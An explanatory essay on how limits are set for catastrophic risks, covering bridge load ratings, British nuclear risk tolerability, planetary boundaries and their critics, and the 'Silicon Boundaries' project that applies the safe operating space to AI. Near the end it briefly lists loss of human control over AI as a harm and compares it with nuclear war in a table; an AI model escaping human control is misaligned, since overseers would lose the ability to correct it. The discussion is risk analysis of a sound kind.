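# Setting limits on the risk of global catastrophe

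## What it means to set a limit on catastrophic risk

Governments and regulators cap the weight of trucks on a bridge, the radiation dose a worker may receive and the chance that the sea will overtop a flood barrier. A limit on catastrophic risk does the same for events that could kill a large part of humanity or end its history, such as nuclear war, an engineered pandemic, extreme climate change or the loss of control over advanced AI. It is a level of risk, pressure or capability that people have decided not to exceed. The idea draws on Earth-system science, which studies the planet's physical and living processes as one system, and on the safety regulation of industries such as nuclear power. The two fields use some of the same words in different senses.

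### Risk, global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

In ordinary speech, "risk" can mean the chance of a harm or the harm itself. A spectator who calls a horse's jump over a high fence risky may think a fall unlikely and mean only that it would be nasty. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives this example and considers chance and consequences together. Its stricter definition of risk is the probability of a particular unwanted event, either within a stated period or as the outcome of a stated situation. A single number therefore can't express a risk, because the event, its severity and the period must be stated along with the probability. The *Definitions* in the US Code of Federal Regulations on bridge inspection also combine probability with consequence, and they allow the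 probability to be based on either counted frequencies or a degree of belief. For global catastrophes, it usually has to be based on a degree of belief because there are so few past cases to count.

Estimates of volcanic risk depend heavily on which event is being estimated. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that an eruption this century destroys humanity's long-term potential at 1 in 10,000. The volcano researchers Cassidy and Mani put the chance of an eruption this century big enough to threaten civilisation at 1 in 6. Both figures could be right, because they are for different events, but *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a review for the UN's disaster-risk office, presents the gap as a sign that Ord's figure is far too low.

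Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills people or ruins lives on a global scale. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) uses the death of 10% of humanity, now some 800 million people, as a reference point rather than a strict threshold. An early and widely used definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses, while Luke Kemp and colleagues set it at the loss of 25% of humanity along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply. The choice of threshold determines which past events count. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people, or as many as 20 million on the higher estimates that Sundaram and Mani cite. It may pass the lowest threshold, but its death toll was at most a fortieth of the 10% mark. The 1918 influenza also fell short of that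 mark, killing 5.4% of the world's population on the highest estimate. The Black Death is the usual example of an event that exceeded it.

Existential risk is a narrower term for the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. The philosopher Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the definition should not be limited to extinction. A nuclear war could leave survivors who live at subsistence level and never rebuild an advanced civilisation, and a totalitarian regime could use new technology to control the whole world permanently. Greaves therefore includes any event that is about as bad as premature extinction ("premature" because humanity will die out eventually anyway).

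This benchmark makes the definition depend on ethics. Whether early extinction would be enormously bad depends on how one values lives that would never begin, and on how one weighs suffering against happiness. Arnscheidt and colleagues avoid the term "existential risk" because using it requires such judgements. The benchmark is also hard to apply in practice, since an observer just after a global takeover could not be certain that it would last. A regulator can write a death toll into a rule much more easily than a loss of potential. Either rule would have to rely on probabilities that people judge beforehand.

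Limits mainly help against human-caused risks, because a rule can cap emissions or forbid an experiment but cannot make large eruptions less frequent. Human-caused risks also seem to need the most attention. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2025 study in which Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh rated the existential potential of volcanoes, asteroids and space weather as low, and found much more uncertainty about climate change, biological agents, nuclear war and AI.

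The division between natural and human-caused risks is blurry. How many people a natural hazard kills depends on how well food systems, governments and infrastructure hold up. Arnscheidt and colleagues argue that early research neglected this vulnerability. People can set standards for it even where they cannot control the hazard. A human-caused risk, meanwhile, may have no single decision-maker in charge. A small number of companies extract most of the fossil fuel behind climate change, but the economy makes this highly profitable, and the demand comes from billions of people with constrained choices.

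### Tipping points, limits and warning levels

The word "threshold" has three meanings. For a road bridge, it could mean the load at which the bridge breaks, the posted weight limit, or the load above which engineers want to check the bridge before a vehicle crosses.

A bridge's posted limit is a decision, and engineers set it below the breaking load, which depends on the structure and its condition. The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), in *Bridge Load Rating and Posting* (2018), gives the example of a county bridge that can carry a 38-ton semi-trailer truck regularly and a 64-ton one at most. Even 64 tons is a permissible load, below the point of collapse. The law allows such trucks 36 tons, so this bridge needs no sign. Where a sign is necessary, the limit on it may be well below what the bridge can bear. According to the Texas transport department's page on *Load Posting*, a bridge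 posted at 18,000 pounds can safely carry a single truck that weighs significantly more. The limit is low because two trucks may meet on the bridge.

Exceeding the warning level, by contrast, requires an investigation before a decision is made. Under the same department's rules on *Superheavy Loads*, engineers must evaluate individual bridges along the route of any load over 254,300 pounds (about 127 tons). The load may still cross if they find the bridges strong enough.

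These levels can also diverge over time. In another case that FHWA describes, an inspector found that a member of a county truss bridge had lost 15% of its cross-section to corrosion. The county allowed farmers to cross the bridge at harvest time with tractors and grain carts that often weighed more than 40 tons together. A new analysis showed that the bridge could carry only 85% of that load. The bridge had weakened while the rule stayed the same, and the county learned of it only through the inspection.

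A tipping point is the natural counterpart of a breaking load. Global Tipping Points (2023), a scientific assessment, defines it as the level beyond which change in part of a system becomes self-perpetuating, often abruptly and often irreversibly. Its successor, Global Tipping Points (2025), reports that warm-water coral reefs are already crossing their tipping point at 1.4°C of global warming. Governments chose the 1.5°C limit in the Paris climate agreement, and it appears to be above the reefs' tipping point. Specialists sometimes call tipping points limits too. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, in *New UN brief highlights governance challenge of Earth system tipping points* (2026), describes them as "critical limits in human pressures". Planetary boundaries are chosen limits, which scientists set short of the zone where serious change becomes likely.

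The comparison with bridges fails in two ways. First, engineers know roughly where a bridge will break, because they can calculate it and have seen other bridges fail. Scientists know less about the Earth. The United Nations University describes varying degrees of certainty about which parts of the system are close to tipping and how soon large changes could come. Second, waiting for proof would not work, because by the time scientists are certain that a system has tipped, it is too late to prevent it.

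The other difference is that some catastrophes have no known tipping point. A laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens, for example, has some chance of a leak at every level of activity, and that chance rises as it does more work. People then have to choose what probability they are willing to accept, and they can't settle that choice by measurement.

### Tolerable, broadly acceptable and added risk

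In HSE's usage, to tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of a benefit, confident that someone is controlling it properly, and to keep reviewing and reducing it rather than treat it as negligible. A broadly acceptable risk is so small that further spending on safety would be unreasonable. HSE puts this level at about 1 in a million a year for one person's risk of death from a particular cause. At the other extreme, a regulator refuses some risks whatever their benefit. In the tolerable region between these two levels, the operator must bring the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", taking into account the cost of each further reduction. The framework is still in use, and HSE said in 2025 that it did not intend to change its principles.

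A risk is tolerable only under certain conditions, and these are harder to meet when the risk is global. HSE holds that the people who bear a risk should make the final judgement about it, with the best technical advice, rather than experts alone. A public inquiry can hear the people who live downstream of a dam, but all of humanity bears the risk of an engineered pandemic, and most people have no say in what the laboratory does and may never benefit from its work.

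Risk can also be absolute or added. On HSE's figures from 1992, a British man of 20 had an absolute risk of about 1 in 1,100 of dying within a year from any cause. If a nearby factory exposes him to an added risk of 1 in a million, his total risk rises by about a tenth of one per cent. People nonetheless demand that involuntary added risks be very small compared with the risks they choose to take. For humanity, the absolute risk is the chance of catastrophe from all sources, and the added risk is the part that one technology or project contributes.

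A limit on added risk does not by itself keep the total down. Fifty nuclear plants can each meet their own limit and together pose a risk that nobody would have approved. In 1988 HSE proposed a limit on the chance of a major accident across a whole programme of reactors. By 1992 it preferred a limit for each plant, because the government would have to decide on new stations one at a time and competing companies might propose them. It still acknowledged that the combined risk from all the plants is what matters to the public. Refusing nuclear power can also add risk, since a country that does so may burn more fossil fuel.

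### Risk per year, per century and per decision

The designers of the Thames Barrier, which protects London from the sea, had to keep the chance of a tide overtopping it below 1 in 1,000 a year. A risk of 0.1% a year sounds remote. If it stays constant, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such event in a century is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^100 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. Both numbers describe the same risk, and most people would find the second more worrying. The conversion also works in reverse. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about 1 in 6, an estimate that critics call subjective. Spread evenly, it comes to some 0.18% a year, or 1 in 550.

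Sometimes the natural unit for a limit is a single decision, such as whether to run an experiment or release a product. The total risk then depends on how often people make such decisions. If each use of some technology has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and people use it ten times a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe over a century is about 63%.

An average over time doesn't show when the danger comes. For radiation workers, the added risk of fatal cancer is close to nil for the first 10 to 20 years and peaks after they have left the work. HSE spreads this risk over the years of exposure only to compare it with ordinary accidents. Similarly, if most of the danger from a new technology falls in its first decade, an average over the century makes that decade look safer than it is.

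### What changes in the long run

If a freak tide overtopped the Thames Barrier, many people might die, but London could rebuild and raise the barrier. Safety regulation relies heavily on being able to learn from failures and correct them. Engineers estimate how often a reactor's parts will fail from the record of similar parts elsewhere, and after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl they could study what the operators had done wrong. But an existential catastrophe, by most definitions, can happen only once, and nobody could correct the limit afterwards.

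We can learn little about the size of the risk from years without a catastrophe. If the true risk were 0.1% a year, the chance of getting through a century unharmed would be about 90%. If it were ten times smaller, the chance would be 99%, so a hundred safe years would hardly help anyone tell the two apart.

Most of the loss would also come after the people who set the limit have died. Greaves points out that an existential catastrophe is so bad mainly because of its effect on the whole future, and only in small part because of the immediate harm. Future generations stand to gain most from prevention, but they have no vote. The present generation can even lower its own risk by passing more of it on to them.

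Ordinary cost-benefit methods discount future harms, which makes them easy to overlook. At 3% a year, a death two centuries from now counts for about 1/370 of a death today. Nuclear regulators judged discounting inappropriate for health, and their policy has been to protect people in the foreseeable future at least as well as people now. This rule is clear for people who will exist, but it gives less guidance about extinction, which would prevent future people from existing. Ethicists dispute whether that wrongs anyone.

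Anyone who sets a limit on catastrophic risk must decide in advance what quantity to limit, at what level, how to detect a breach, and what should happen after one. American bridge rules settle all four. They state the limit as a weight and derive its level from a calculation of what the bridge can carry. Inspectors normally visit every two years. Under the *Inspection procedures* in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bridge must be re-rated within three months of a change in its condition that warrants a new rating, and any new sign the rating calls for must go up within a further 30 days. A bridge that cannot carry 3 tons must close. All four decisions are much harder for a global catastrophe. The limit could be stated as a probability, a number of deaths, an amount of warming or the abilities of a machine, and people would need a way to detect a breach before the harm arrives.

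## How planetary boundaries are drawn

Each planetary boundary sets a limit on how far people may alter one process that helps keep the Earth stable, such as climate regulation or the flow of fresh water. There are nine boundaries, and the "safe operating space" is the range of conditions within all of them.

### From a process to a number

*Planetary Boundaries*, a guide for general readers from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, explains the method. Scientists first choose a process that regulates the state of the whole planet, then a control variable, a measurable quantity that shows how far people have changed that process. Ideally the control variable is the factor that dominates the process. Where that is impractical, scientists use a stand-in, such as the extinction rate of species for the genetic diversity of life.

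Researchers then estimate a zone of uncertainty. They look for the level of change that would take the planet well outside the conditions of the last 12,000 years and would risk destabilising the process, using records of past climates, computer models, published studies and expert judgement. They can't identify a single value from this evidence, so the zone is a range. The risk rises within the range, though the evidence there is scattered, and there is good evidence that damage is likely above it. Researchers place the boundary at the lower, cautious end.

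For carbon dioxide, the range is 350 to 450 parts per million (ppm) of the atmosphere, and the boundary is 350 ppm. *Planetary Health Check 2025*, an annual assessment of the boundaries, bases this figure on past climates and models (Sakschewski, Caesar et al., 2025). These suggest that the risk of irreversible changes, such as large-scale melting of the polar ice sheets, rises significantly above that level.

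The air held about 280 ppm of carbon dioxide before industrialisation. The concentration passed 350 ppm in 1987, according to Thompson (2026) in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them*. Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) gives a concentration of 425.6 ppm for 2025, about three-quarters of the way across the zone from 350 to 450 ppm. The previous year's Health Check gave 423 ppm. If the concentration keeps rising by about 3 ppm a year, it will pass 450 ppm by about 2034.

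The warming that follows from a given concentration takes a long time to arrive in full. A common estimate is that the planet eventually warms by about 3°C each time carbon dioxide doubles. The eventual warming in °C from a concentration of C ppm is then

3 × log₂(C / 280),

which gives about 1°C for 350 ppm and 2°C for 450 ppm. Other greenhouse gases add to this. Climate change therefore has a second control variable, radiative forcing, which measures the net effect of all human activities on the planet's energy balance. Its boundary is 1 watt per square metre and its high-risk line is 1.5. The 2025 reading was 2.97, so by this measure the climate is deep in the high-risk zone, even though carbon dioxide alone has not reached 450 ppm.

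A planetary boundary caps a pressure on the environment but doesn't give the probability of catastrophe. The standard for the Thames Barrier specifies how often a tide may overtop it, but the carbon dioxide boundary of 350 ppm comes with no estimate of the chance of catastrophe at 350, 425 or 450 ppm. Sakschewski and colleagues write that damage becomes more likely the further people go beyond a boundary, but that researchers cannot yet describe the increase precisely. Capping the risk itself would require an estimate of how it changes with the pressure.

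### From guard rails to an annual check

The German Advisory Council on Global Change worked out a similar idea with the Potsdam institute in the late 1990s. Biermann and Kim (2020), in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, describe this "tolerable windows" approach as a close forerunner of planetary boundaries. Instead of starting from a policy and forecasting the damage, as a conventional analysis does, the council first named risks that people should not tolerate. It called these limits guard rails, and then looked for the courses of development that stay inside them, which together form the window. One guard rail was 2°C of global warming, a figure that governments accepted in the Paris agreement of 2015.

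The council openly described a guard rail as a "normative stipulation", a decision about what is intolerable. The 29 scholars who proposed planetary boundaries in 2009, led by Johan Rockström, put more weight on science. One of them, the physicist Hans-Joachim Schellnhuber, had led both the German council and the Potsdam institute. The group acknowledged that a "safe" distance from danger depends on how societies choose to deal with risk. Biermann and Kim object that this acknowledgement had no effect on how the group worked. Almost all its members were natural scientists, and they did not systematically seek the views of governments or civil society.

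The group left some boundaries without a number because it judged the science too uncertain. Will Steffen led a revision in 2015 that adjusted several values and identified climate change and the state of the living world as the two boundaries connected to all the others. Katherine Richardson led another in 2023, which was the first to assess all nine boundaries in full, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Planetary Boundaries*. The Potsdam institute has published a Health Check every year since 2024.

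The 2025 edition used 13 control variables for the nine processes, and the table gives one for each. For forests, the ocean and ozone, values below the boundary are dangerous. For the other processes, values above it are.

| Process | Control variable | Boundary | High-risk line | Reading in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Carbon dioxide in the air | 350 ppm | 450 ppm | 423 ppm |
| Biosphere integrity | Extinctions per million species a year | 10 | 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
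| Land-system change | Share of original forest still standing | 75% | 54% | 59% |
| Freshwater change | Share of land where people have disturbed river flow | 12.9% | 50% | 22.6% |
| Nutrient (biogeochemical) flows | Nitrogen taken from the air for farming, million tonnes a year | 62 | 82 | 165 |
| Ocean acidification | Saturation of seawater with aragonite, a mineral in shells and corals | 2.86 | 2.75 | 2.84 |
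| Aerosol loading | Difference in airborne particles between the hemispheres (optical depth) | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.063 |
| Ozone depletion | Ozone in the upper atmosphere, Dobson units | 277 | 263 | 285.7 |
| Novel entities, such as plastics and synthetic chemicals | Share of synthetic chemicals released without adequate safety tests | 0% | None set | Above 0% |

The 2009 group concluded that people had crossed three boundaries: climate change, biodiversity loss and the nitrogen cycle. The count rose to four in 2015 with land use, and to six in 2023 with fresh water and novel entities. It was still six in the first Health Check in 2024, and ocean acidification made it seven in 2025. The latest edition, Planetary Health Check (2026), published on 21 September, again counts seven. *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends* (Sangomla, 2026) reports that climate change,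 biosphere integrity, nutrient flows and novel entities are in the high-risk zone. Aerosols and ozone remain within their boundaries. *Seven of the nine planetary boundaries are broken* (We Don't Have Time, 2026) reports that they are also the only two to have improved over the past decade.

The rise from three crossed boundaries to seven overstates how much the planet changed in those years, because scientists were also adding and moving boundaries. Chemical pollution, the forerunner of novel entities, could not count as crossed in 2009 because it had no numerical boundary. In 2025, the ocean's aragonite level was less than 1% below its boundary, which scientists had just tightened. They put the 1750 level at 3.57 and set the boundary at about 80% of it. The ocean is certainly becoming more acidic, but the date of the crossing depends partly on that revision. Other boundaries have been loosened.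 The nitrogen boundary was 35 million tonnes a year in 2009 and is now 62 million, although current use is far above both.

Readings also change when the data are revised. *A Living Planet* (2026), by Globaïa, the studio that illustrates the Health Check, shows 64% of original forest still standing, up from 59% in the 2025 report. The rise probably comes from a revised estimate, since forests could hardly have grown back that much in a year when pressure on every crossed boundary increased. The count of crossed boundaries also treats a small excess the same as a large one, such as nitrogen use, which is more than two and a half times its boundary.

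### The Holocene and the amount of caution

Every boundary measures a departure from a chosen earlier state of the Earth. The framework uses the Holocene, the warm and stable period that began about 11,700 years ago. Modern humans have existed for some 200,000 years, and for most of that time they were a few million hunter-gatherers. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, once the average temperature had settled at about 14°C and stayed within half a degree of it. The population has grown from fewer than 10 million at the start of the Holocene to more than 8 billion now. The Potsdam institute concludes that the Holocene is the only state we know can support the modern world.

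That is a sensible reason for caution when a mistake would be irreversible, but it doesn't show that a somewhat warmer planet would be unsafe. *Conceptualizing World-Earth System resilience* (2022) says there is no evidence that modern societies can exist in conditions substantially different from the Holocene, but such evidence could hardly exist, since no modern society has lived in those conditions. Other scientists don't expect to keep Holocene conditions. *Our future in the Anthropocene biosphere* expresses the hope of stabilising the planet in a state that is warmer but still safe.

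The framework's developers don't propose a return to 280 ppm either, which they call impossible. They aim for "Holocene-like" conditions, which leaves them room to choose a number. The Potsdam institute argues that 350 ppm qualifies because it corresponds to about 0.4°C of warming, within the Holocene's half-degree range. By the calculation above, though, the eventual warming would be about 1°C, outside that range. Sakschewski and colleagues defend 350 ppm partly by arguing that it fits the Paris goal of 1.5°C. A boundary can be good even if its supporters give different reasons for it, but the Holocene record alone doesn't yield 350 ppm.

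The choice of reference state also depends on how far ahead people plan. Sakschewski and colleagues write that the planet would probably stay Holocene-like for another 50,000 years if people avoid crossing too many irreversible tipping points. That prospect matters much more to a society that plans for the long run than to one that plans for the next few decades.

The same evidence can support different boundaries, depending on how cautious people choose to be. Carbon dioxide passed the lower end of its range in 1987 and the middle, 400 ppm, around 2015, but it has not yet passed the upper end. Scientists can report how wide the range is, but where to set the boundary within it depends on how people weigh a possible catastrophe against the benefits of the activities that cause the pressure. Fertiliser, for example, pollutes rivers but also helps feed people.

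*Sounding the Alarm*, a paper on health and global environmental change, notes that planetary boundaries are set well short of the suspected thresholds, but that nobody knows the size of the margin with certainty. If a threshold is actually lower than its estimated range suggests, even a boundary at the cautious lower end of that range may be too high.

### Processes with no known global tipping point

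Some Earth scientists doubted from the start that every boundary protects against a real danger point. The ice sheets may well have one, but Biermann and Kim report that there is little evidence so far of a global threshold for land use, fresh water or biodiversity, and critics concluded that the choice of boundaries and their values was arbitrary. The ecologist Montoya and colleagues wrote that the idea of planetary boundaries adds nothing to the understanding of threats to biodiversity, lacks evidence and promotes "pernicious policies".

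Rockström and colleagues replied that such attacks confuse planetary boundaries with tipping points. A boundary marks where risk rises above a safe level, and the risk may rise smoothly. Richardson compares it to blood pressure, where a high reading makes a heart attack more likely but doesn't guarantee one. The 2009 paper contributed to the confusion by using the word "threshold" throughout. The 2015 revision stated that a boundary is not the same as a global threshold or tipping point.

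This reply is partly convincing, because a limit can be useful even without a tipping point, as speed limits are. But the exact numbers are then harder to defend. If a tipping point lies between two levels of forest loss, there is a physical reason to stop before the lower one. If the harm grows with each hectare lost, setting the limit at 75% of the original forest is a judgement about how much harm to accept, and someone with different priorities could reasonably choose 70% or 85%.

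A second argument is that the processes depend on one another. Large changes in rivers and soil moisture affect how much plants grow. Plant growth affects how much carbon the land absorbs, and therefore the climate, which does have tipping points. Land and ocean have absorbed more than half of the greenhouse gases that people emitted over the past 150 years, so losing that capacity would matter globally. However, Biermann and Kim write that scientists still do not understand whether tipping points below the global scale could lead to global transitions. On present evidence, the boundaries for land and fresh water depend on more steps of inference than the one for carbon dioxide.

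Choosing the control variable is also difficult. For biodiversity, the 2009 version used only the extinction rate. Critics pointed out that this rate has varied greatly over the Earth's history and that data on the number and distribution of species are limited. The 2015 revision broadened the measure and described the new variables as interim. The boundary for novel entities departs furthest from the method. Nobody has estimated a zone of uncertainty for plastics and synthetic chemicals as a whole, so the limit is zero releases without adequate safety tests. Whether this limit is met depends on how carefully people behave, which is a poor measure of how close the planet is to harm. The 2025 and 2026 Health Checks still place novel entities in the high-risk zone, although no numerical threshold for that zone exists.

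Another objection is that people can treat a limit as permission. When *Nature* published the 2009 paper, its editors worried that policymakers might use the boundaries to justify damaging the environment right up to the line. That possibility can't be ruled out, and several of the scientists who commented at the time thought some of the limits were already too generous.

### Local harm and global averages

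A global figure can look safe while people in one region suffer. The aerosol boundary limits the difference in airborne particles between the northern and southern hemispheres, since an imbalance can shift where rain falls. Globaïa puts that difference at 0.06 for 2026, within the boundary of 0.10. Over South Asia alone, the optical depth of the particles is 0.32. The global measure may work for protecting rainfall patterns, but it doesn't protect people in Delhi from the air they breathe. Similarly, the global average for ozone is within its boundary, but a hole still opens over Antarctica.

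The main response to this criticism has been to change the method. The 2015 revision added regional boundaries for nutrients, land use and fresh water, with maps of where the pressure falls. The control variable for fresh water has also changed. The 2009 version capped the amount of water people use worldwide, so a country with plenty of rain could offset one that drained its rivers. The present version measures the share of land on which people have disturbed the natural flow, so a drained river counts wherever it is. The measure still can't show how many people depended on that river.

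Even with these changes, planetary boundaries remain global limits rather than local standards. *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024) notes that the boundaries' designers did not intend people to divide them up for regions or ecosystems. Sakschewski and colleagues present the framework as a complement to local rules such as chemical safety standards. Governments have still wanted local numbers. The Netherlands and New Zealand have translated the boundaries into national terms, and Amsterdam has used them in city planning.

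### Safe and just boundaries

The first versions of the framework did not address how to divide a global limit among people. Steffen and colleagues wrote in 2015 that the boundaries do not dictate how societies should develop, and that political decisions about this must take account of equity. Equity matters because a cap on nitrogen or carbon is much harder on people who have yet to benefit from either. The economist Kate Raworth had pointed out in 2012 that a decent life for everyone requires a minimum use of resources. Raworth drew this minimum as an inner ring and the planetary boundaries as an outer one, with a doughnut-shaped space between them. The width of that space depends on population and technology. If the minimum for everyone exceeds what the planet can bear, there is no space left until population or technology changes.

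The Earth Commission, an international group of scientists that also includes Rockström, took up both ideas in 2023 and published "safe and just Earth system boundaries" for five of the nine processes: climate, the living world, fresh water, nutrients and aerosols. A safe boundary protects the stability of the Earth, and a just boundary also has to protect people from significant harm, such as loss of life or livelihood, displacement, hunger and chronic disease. The commission then added minimum levels of access to the essentials of a dignified life.

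The new test made a few of the limits stricter. For climate, the commission's safe boundary is 1.5°C of warming, but its just boundary is 1.0°C because vulnerable communities already suffer severe effects below 1.5°C. Warming is now about 1.4°C, so the world has passed the just boundary. The just boundary is much stricter than the safe one but close to the original carbon dioxide boundary of 2009. By the calculation above, that boundary of 350 ppm would also eventually lead to about 1°C of warming, before counting other gases.

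Sakschewski and colleagues report that the two frameworks broadly agree on which boundaries people have crossed, and they take this as a sign that the results are robust. The agreement is modest support, because the commission built on planetary-boundaries research and the two efforts share a leading author. It wasn't automatic, though, since the commission chose mostly different control variables, intending to apply them regionally and locally.

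Even a just boundary doesn't determine how to share what remains. An equal share of the planetary boundary for nitrogen would be a little under 8 kilograms per person a year, compared with average use of about 20 today. A government could argue instead for shares based on farmland, past use or ability to pay for alternatives, and each rule would favour different countries. The Dutch assessment applied several such fairness principles when translating the boundaries to the national level.

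## Applying the safe operating space to other catastrophes and to AI

Planetary boundaries don't specify a probability of catastrophe, and they describe danger to the Earth more precisely than danger to people. Research on global catastrophic risk uses probabilities but is often vague about how large a loss must be to count. *Managing and mitigating future public health risks* (2025) reports that the two literatures seldom engage with each other, and that researchers on planetary boundaries expect disaster from slow changes while those on global catastrophic risk expect it from sudden events. Researchers have tried to join the two approaches since 2014, and in 2026 a group at Oxford applied the idea of a safe operating space to AI.

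### Choosing the probability first

*Integrating the planetary boundaries and global catastrophic risk paradigms* (Baum and Handoh, 2014) combines the two paradigms in a framework called Boundary Risk for Humanity and Nature. Seth Baum studies global catastrophic risk, and Itsuki Handoh studies how phosphorus moves through land and sea.

The first change was to replace a fixed boundary with a probability. *Planetary Boundaries and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum, 2014) illustrates this with the carbon dioxide boundary of 350 ppm. Staying below it makes the survival of the ice sheets probable, but not certain. Under the new framework, people first decide what probability of crossing a tipping point they will accept, and then calculate the boundary that keeps the risk within that limit.

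Suppose that a tipping point lies somewhere between 350 and 450 ppm, and that every value in between is equally likely. The chance that a concentration of C ppm has passed it is then

(C − 350) / 100.

A society that accepts a 5% chance of crossing the tipping point could go up to 355 ppm, and one that accepts 20% could go up to 370. At the 2025 concentration of 425.6 ppm, the chance would be about 76%. If researchers instead thought there was a 10% chance that the tipping point lies below 350 ppm, the existing boundary would be too high for the society that accepts 5%.

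The even spread in this example is made up, and scientists can't yet supply the real one. The framework therefore doesn't produce better numbers by itself, but it separates disagreement over where the tipping point lies from disagreement over how much risk to accept. A single figure hides that difference, whereas the framework requires someone who objects to 350 ppm to say which of the two they dispute.

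Baum and Handoh's other change was to draw separate boundaries for nature and humanity. The first is an ordinary planetary boundary, and the second is meant to keep civilisation from passing a tipping point. They use the second to redefine global catastrophic risk as the risk of "crossing a large and damaging human system threshold". On this definition, an event is a global catastrophe if civilisation cannot absorb it and return to roughly its former state. A plague that killed 10% of humanity might not qualify if societies recovered, while a less deadly event might qualify if it broke the systems that everyone depends on.

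This is clearer in theory than a death toll but harder to use. Baum (2018), in *Resilience to Global Catastrophe*, acknowledges that nobody knows how severe a shock global civilisation can take. The Akkadian and Mayan civilisations collapsed, but they were regional and lacked anything like today's trade and technology, which could make a civilisation more or less resilient. Trade lets one region feed another after a disaster, but it also means that one supplier's failure can halt factories around the world.

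Phosphorus shows why the two boundaries may need to be far apart. Farmers use it as fertiliser, and the excess washes into rivers and the sea, where it feeds algae and lowers the oxygen in the water. In the worst case, large parts of the ocean lose their oxygen and most of the life in them dies. That would be a catastrophe for nature, but Baum doubts that it would be one for humanity, because civilisation might manage without seafood. GCRI's *Itsuki Handoh Gives Online Lecture On Phosphorus and Chemical Pollution* (2013) also records Handoh's suggestion that running out of phosphate rock, the source of the fertiliser, may be the more serious problem for people. A planetary boundary for phosphorus may therefore suit the ocean but not measure the danger to human survival well.

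Whether damage to nature leads on to a human catastrophe is the main question that Baum and Handoh leave open. Cernev, in a paper for the UN's disaster-risk office, *Global catastrophic risk and planetary boundaries*, approaches it through four scenarios:

| | Planetary boundaries mostly respected | Planetary boundaries extensively crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **Low catastrophic risk** | Stable Earth | Earth Under Threat |
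| **High catastrophic risk** | Earth Under Uncertainty | Global Collapse |

Without ambitious policy, Cernev expects both of the mixed worlds to drift into Global Collapse. This is plausible for Earth Under Threat, since a deteriorating environment can drive migration and conflict. It is less clear why a high risk of nuclear war would lead people to cross planetary boundaries. The scenarios are narratives, and Cernev doesn't estimate how fast the drift would be. Seven boundaries have now been crossed, so the world is arguably already in the right-hand column. Its row depends on whose estimate of catastrophic risk one believes.

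### Silicon Boundaries

In March 2026 the Oxford Sustainable Finance Group and Theia Finance Labs, a research organisation in Berlin, applied the safe operating space to AI. *Silicon Boundaries* defines the limits of this space as the points past which AI and related technologies do more harm by destabilising society than they bring in benefits. The reasoning is that societies need conditions such as trust between people, working institutions and reasonable health to function, and that AI can erode them.

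The project's first framework has 45 boundaries in nine categories: information, social cohesion, political stability, economic participation, health, security, financial stability, rights, and the environment. In the launch report, Thomä and Caldecott, who direct the project, list harms as different as youth mental health (under social cohesion), autonomous weapons (security), and loss of human control (political stability). The space also has a lower edge, because a society that uses too little AI gives up benefits. In this respect it is closer to Raworth's doughnut than to the original planetary boundaries.

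None of the 45 boundaries has an agreed number yet. A diagram in the launch report shows 1.5°C for carbon but question marks for screen time and computing power. Thomä and Caldecott put figures on some harms, such as a 26% higher risk of death from loneliness, but that figure does not measure how much loneliness a society can bear or how much of it AI causes. They write that the science is not settled, and that the effects of computing depend on how people use it as well as on the amount. The group is now working on usable thresholds.

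The project's most distinctive claim is that society can move the boundaries, and can safely absorb more AI with stronger regulation, better digital education and robust institutions. Oxford Sustainable Finance Group's *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns* (2026) adds that the boundaries come closer when institutions weaken or when companies design products to exploit people's vulnerabilities. Thomä contrasts this with climate change, where "the physics does not negotiate", and gives 1.5°C and 2°C as examples of physical thresholds. That overstates the contrast, since governments chose both figures. Ice sheets have tipping points that nobody can move, but people can change how much harm a given amount of warming does, for instance by building sea walls.

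Movable boundaries are realistic, but they create two difficulties for enforcement. A company could claim that its safeguards have widened the safe operating space, so someone else would have to check the claim. And if every improvement in safeguards justifies more use of AI, society can end up using more AI without reducing the risk.

Unlike a planetary boundary, which leaves a margin before serious damage becomes likely, a Silicon Boundary is the point where harms overtake benefits. A society that stops there has already suffered harms as large as the benefits it gained. If irreversible change begins earlier, the boundary comes too late to prevent it. A workable limit would need a margin, whose size would depend on how quickly society could reverse course.

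### Three cases

Planetary boundaries work best when scientists can measure the pressure, it builds up gradually, there is a stable earlier state for comparison, and people have time to pull back after going too far. Phosphorus pollution, nuclear war and loss of control of an AI system meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Phosphorus in the ocean | Nuclear war | Loss of control of AI |
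|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable control variable | Fertiliser use and the flow into the sea | Weapons and soot, but not the chance of war | None agreed |
| Gradual accumulation | Over thousands of years | Of weapons, but not of the war | Of access and abilities, but not of the trigger |
| Stable reference state | The flow before industry | Decades without nuclear war, which are weak evidence of safety | None, because the systems keep changing |
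| Time to retreat | Long before the tipping point, very little after it | Only before the war begins | Before the trigger, and perhaps after a lesser failure |

Farmers spread about 18.2 million tonnes of mined phosphorus on cropland each year, according to Sakschewski and colleagues. The boundary is 6.2 million tonnes, and the high-risk line is 11.2 million. By these figures, this is one of the worst breaches of any boundary, but the ocean responds very slowly.

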